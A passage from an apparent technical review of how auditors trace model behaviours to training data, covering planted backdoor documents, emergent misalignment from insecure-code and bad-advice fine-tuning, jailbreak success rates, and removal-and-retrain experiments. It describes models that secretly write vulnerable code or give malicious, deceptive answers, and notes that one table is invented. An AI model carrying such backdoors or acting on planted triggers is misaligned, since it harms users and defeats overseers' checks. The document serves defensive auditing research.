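Planted pretraining documents may also look different from the output they cause. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, some documents stated the connection between the trigger and the attacker's command as a fact, and the finished agent acted on it. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes altering less than 0.005% of a model's training data to teach it a secret sequence that never appears in that data. A search for text that resembles the output could easily miss such documents. Influence functions might find them, but only if the estimates are accurate enough.

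*Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes applying RepT to trillions of tokens as a substantial engineering challenge, and leaves open whether RepT can trace subtle behaviours that arise from many documents together. Hu and colleagues recommend screening the data but consider monitoring the agent's actions more practical, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

Researchers could test a more realistic case without a pretraining corpus by planting 250 documents among the 939,343 fine-tuning examples that Reddy and colleagues scored. The poison share would be 0.027%, which is still far above the share in the 250-document study but nearly 200 times lower than in the RepT backdoor test.

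## Removing flagged documents and retraining

A high influence score is only a lead, because it is estimated without retraining. To find out whether a suspected cluster of documents caused an output, the auditor has to remove the cluster, retrain the model and check the output again. Hammoudeh and Lowd did this with attacks they had planted in small models. In language models, most of the evidence comes from harmful data that nobody planted as a backdoor.

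### Designing the test

Removing documents also shortens training and changes which documents share a batch, and either change can alter the model's outputs. The basic control is to retrain after removing the same number of random documents. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee deleted a random half of a fine-tuning dataset, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9%. Without this control, an auditor who removed the highest-ranked half and saw a similar fall might have attributed it to the influence ranking.

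A random control isn't enough if the suspected documents share a topic. In the Tibet case, suppose the auditor finds 300 insecure code samples that mention Tibet. The matched control is to remove 300 other code samples that mention Tibet. These are invented results:

| Documents removed | Vulnerable code, Tibet prompts | Vulnerable code, neutral prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 19% |
| 300 suspected samples | 20% | 19% |
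| 300 random documents | 27% | 19% |
| 300 other code samples that mention Tibet | 26% | 19% |

This pattern would suggest that the suspected samples are the cause. If the last row also showed 20%, the cause would more likely be code about Tibet in general, and the auditor would have no reason to single out the 300.

Because identical training runs give different results, the auditor also needs several runs per condition. If the rate of vulnerable code has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 7 points with one run each and 2 points with 12 runs each. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 12 runs, combining four random initialisations with three data orders. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed its results.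 *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the data order fixed, so that reshuffling couldn't explain a difference between runs.

The auditor should also test the retrained model's other abilities. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, removal seemed to work well against a habit of citing ethical theories, but the retrained model also scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other behaviour they tested, so the fine-tuning had probably just gone badly.

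### Cheaper versions of the test

If the suspected documents are in the fine-tuning data, the auditor can retrain from the model as it was before fine-tuning, which is usually practical. Retraining is harder if they are in the pretraining data. Restarting from a late checkpoint saves computation, but the model may already have learned the behaviour by then. For example, if 250 planted documents are scattered at random through the data and training is 90% complete at that checkpoint, the model has already been trained on about 225 of them, and removing the other 25 would probably change nothing.

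An auditor can also retrain on less data. Rosser and Lee used a 1% sample of a fine-tuning dataset, about 25,000 examples, and trained a LoRA add-on instead of the full model. A 1% sample would contain only two or three of 250 planted documents, so the auditor would have to keep the whole suspected cluster and sample only the rest. The cluster would then be about 100 times as concentrated as in the original data.

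The auditor can also retrain a smaller model, provided it shows the behaviour when trained on all the data. If the behaviour persists after the flagged documents are removed, that is only weak evidence that they didn't cause it in the original model, because models differ in which documents influence them. Paulo and colleagues compared influence rankings of the same examples across models. Between training runs of one model, the rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on one dataset and sometimes negative on two others. Filtering a model's data generally had less effect when they used another model's scores instead of its own.

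### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

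This is a useful test for attribution because the researchers know which dataset is responsible, but there is no trigger to search for and the harmful answers look nothing like the training examples. It is easier than finding planted documents in one respect, since the bad examples usually make up half or all of the data.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, and had another model judge the answers. About 45% were misaligned, compared with under 5% before fine-tuning. To measure influence, they gave each answer a weight according to how far its rating was from the average for that question. Good and bad answers therefore had opposite signs, and features common to both largely cancelled. They removed 20% of the examples in various ways and retrained:

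| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | About 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the safety classifier WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

So the ranking is informative, but removing the top fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. This is another instance of the group effect, because the other 80% have much the same effect on the model. Training on small subsets alone shows the differences more clearly. Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten equal parts by influence and trained a model on each. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave a rate about 20 points below it.

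Another experiment used a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached only 0.917. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%, so telling bad examples from good ones is a different task from finding the bad examples that contribute most to misalignment.

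The most influential examples tended to be confident and blatantly wrong. One told a user to explain an employment gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But confidence and blatant error correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

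### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence, their method based on trait directions in a model's activations, on four datasets. Half the examples in each were ordinary, and the other half were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or school mathematics with mistakes, depending on the dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and had a language model rate how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. They then removed the most or least influential examples and retrained.

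Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the evil score, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest influence scores often produced a much higher evil score than training on everything. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected examples. An auditor who tested only the model trained on the full dataset might have seen almost no problem.

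Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper approximations. They leave out the Hessian and ignore how an example's gradient passes through the model's earlier layers. What remains is the inner product of the trait direction $v$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. That gradient is roughly related to the gap between the activations for the training answer $y$ and those for the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway. This gives the projection difference,

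$$v^\top\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt. Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(x,y)$, which needs no gradient and no new answer from the model.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |

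(The last two times leave out the preparation of the inverse Hessian.) The approximations worked well when the bad examples were close to the trait, as with extreme opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. Wrong sums don't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. Insecure code can look just as ordinary, so a security auditor should probably use the gradient-based version if possible.

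Concept Influence also gave more relevant results than ordinary influence when the training examples were grouped by sparse-autoencoder feature. For a violent answer from the model trained on extreme opinions, its top groups concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime, rather than tax and legal terms. Removing whole groups with high Concept Influence reduced the evil score more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence. But the difference was largest when 25% to 80% of the data was removed, and the top fifth of the features covered about 70% of the examples. Such groups help an auditor understand an output but are far too broad to isolate a few hundred planted documents.

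A smaller experiment by Kowal and colleagues comes closer to that goal. They put a backdoor into a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They then compared its internal features with the original model's and selected the new ones, without using the trigger. When they ranked the training examples by their influence on these features, they found the planted examples with an AUPRC of up to 0.946. The method requires a copy of the model from before the suspect training, and nobody has shown that it works on a large model.

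### Filtering a fifth of a dataset

Reddy and colleagues' comparison of insecure and secure programs was also a test on emergent misalignment. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, gradient similarity separated the programs with an AUROC of 0.604. As a control, they used the original model and got 0.552, so half of Qwen's small advantage over chance existed before any training on insecure code. For Mistral, the AUROC rose from 0.431 with the original model to 0.865 with the fine-tuned one, so its advantage appeared only after the training. When they used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the programs with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUROC fell to 0.247, so secure programs usually ranked above insecure ones.

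Reddy and colleagues then applied their method, SimpleLoRIF, to Tulu 3, a widely used collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Earlier research had found that even harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's refusals. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset and removed the most similar 20%. They call the rest SafeTulu. They used a 600-million-parameter model to score the examples quickly, and trained four larger models on SafeTulu.

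To measure safety, they used an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. These are the attack's success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Worst 20% removed, by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
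| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that SafeTulu cuts attack success "by up to 22%". This is the relative reduction for the Qwen model, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. For the largest model, the relative reduction is 40%, or 4.7 points, but random removal accounts for 2.0 of those points. A second attack, which uses a series of innocent-looking questions, also had its lowest success rate with SafeTulu on all four models. The models' general abilities stayed about the same.

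These results are good evidence that gradients contain safety information that a reader of the text would miss, but they aren't evidence that a small cluster was responsible, because a fifth of Tulu 3 is about 188,000 examples. On the Llama 1B model, removing 5%, or 47,000 examples, lowered the attack's success rate only from 38.0% to 35.0%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. With 40% removed, the rate was 39.0%.

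The removed examples also had no obvious common theme. Some were plain refusals of harmful requests. In one mathematics collection, the removed examples contained Python error messages 1.7 times as often as those that remained. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive and don't claim that error messages make a model less safe. An auditor reading these examples would have had little reason to suspect them.

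### Finding and suppressing toxic text

*IF-GUIDE* began with a removal test on pretraining data. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their average influence on toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the data and retraining from scratch reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

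*IF-GUIDE* identifies two problems with the scores. Documents can rank highly because of punctuation and common words, and a single score for a long document hides a short toxic passage. Its method subtracts each document's influence on harmless completions from its score and splits the result by token. It then marks the highest-scoring 1% of tokens and the tokens on either side of them, giving priority to documents that contain many high-scoring tokens, until it has marked 2% of all tokens.

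The method then keeps the marked tokens in the data but reverses their effect on training. If $T$ is the set of marked positions in a document, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),$$

with $\lambda=1$. The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens, and the second penalises it for predicting the marked ones.

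The main test gave each model thousands of prompts and sampled 25 completions per prompt. The percentages are the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion:

| Model | Ordinary training | Toxic documents replaced | Marked tokens suppressed | Perplexity, ordinary / suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.8 / 26.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 20.8 / 21.9 |
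| Pythia 1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.7 / 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.8 / 23.0 |

Suppression worked far better than replacing documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged, though it made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning existing models with the same loss nearly avoided this problem, raising perplexity by at most 0.5%. The same classifier helped select the toxic examples and scored the results, so the scores may overstate how well the method works. With a different classifier, designed for subtler toxicity, the toxicity rate for Pythia 1B fell from 56.3% to 23.0%.

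An auditor can't conclude from the fall in toxicity that the marked tokens caused the original problem, because the comparison changes both the scores and the training loss. Penalising toxic words could teach a model to avoid them whichever documents it had learned them from. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers found a direction in the suppressed model's activations that separates toxic from harmless prompts. Pushing the activations the opposite way made the model produce toxic text for every prompt, so it had apparently learned to suppress toxic language, not just failed to learn it.

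### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Luo and colleagues compared deleting training examples with rewriting the same ones. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts and replaced the answers.

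Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Using other weights didn't help. Replacing the examples' answers with statements that the question can't be answered did consistently increase abstention, and by much more than making the same change to random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo 2 7B. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test whether a model refuses such requests, and XSTest checks that it doesn't refuse harmless ones. Higher is better on all three:

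| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete those predicted to weaken refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Delete those predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Rewrite those predicted to strengthen refusal, as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
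| Rewrite random examples, as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |

Deleting the two sets from opposite ends of the ranking should have had opposite effects, but the WildJailbreak and HarmBench scores were identical. Rewriting raised the WildJailbreak score by 0.088, but the model also refused many more harmless requests.

Unlike deletion, rewriting teaches the model something new, so a strong effect shows that these prompts are a good place to teach it, not that the old answers caused the old behaviour. Rewriting random examples had only a small effect, which does suggest that the influence ranking finds relevant prompts, even when deleting them accomplishes little. Once an auditor has confirmed a cluster by other means, replacing its answers with safe ones might repair the model better than deletion, especially if some of the planted documents are still in the data. Luo and colleagues didn't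 test this on planted data.

### When removal changes nothing

If the output stays the same after removal and retraining, the auditor may have removed the wrong documents, or removed the right ones but left in others that have the same effect. There may also be no small group of documents that causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee's results illustrate how hard it can be to tell which explanation is correct.

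In one study, researchers examined seven habits that OLMo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples with a language-model judge, linear probes, similarity of activations and EK-FAC, then removed the top 10% or 25%. This mostly worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusals of harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained the wording about valid feelings, yet removing the top 10% for that habit didn't reduce it.

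To check that the methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method | Financial examples left in the data | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
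| Similarity of activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC's advantage over random removal is 1.8 points. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference from sampling alone is about 1.7 points, so EK-FAC may not have helped at all. On its own, EK-FAC's failure on the seven habits is therefore weak evidence about their causes. But the judge and the probe passed this check and also failed on most of the habits, so it is less likely that the failures came from flagging the wrong documents. An auditor can run the same check by planting a few harmless documents with a known effect and seeing whether the method finds them.

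Redundant documents are a particular danger with planted data. In the earlier example with one weight, the model still showed the behaviour 84% of the time after 240 of 250 identical documents were removed. The auditor can look for near-duplicates and other documents from the same source, remove them in stages and retrain after each stage. If a small group is responsible, the behaviour should drop sharply once most of the group is gone, while removing the same number of random documents should do little. Rosser and Lee used the judge's ranking to remove documents in stages for the habit of presenting both sides. The habit declined at the same rate as with random removal, which suggests that no small group was responsible.

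Examples similar to a flagged one can also appear in an earlier stage of training. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had trained on a mixture that included Tulu 3, and Rosser and Lee say the fine-tuning data reuses material from it. If an example is removed from the fine-tuning data, the model might therefore still have learned the same thing from the earlier data.

A direct check for a diffuse cause is to train on data unrelated to the behaviour. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on programming problems, and most of the habits still appeared, though some were weaker. They think the model had already learned to act as an assistant and that almost any fine-tuning brings out the habits that go with that role. No search of the fine-tuning data could find a small group of documents behind such a habit.

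Training on programming problems, by contrast, didn't increase refusals, but they returned when Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest. This suggests also testing a suspected cluster by adding it to clean data and seeing whether the behaviour appears. Adding the cluster can reveal its effect even when removing it doesn't, because duplicates elsewhere in the original data can sustain the behaviour after removal. This test needs the same controls, with random and matched documents added in equal numbers. The clean data should also include similar tasks in a similar format, since Clarke and colleagues found that a few poisoned examples may not install a backdoor without them.
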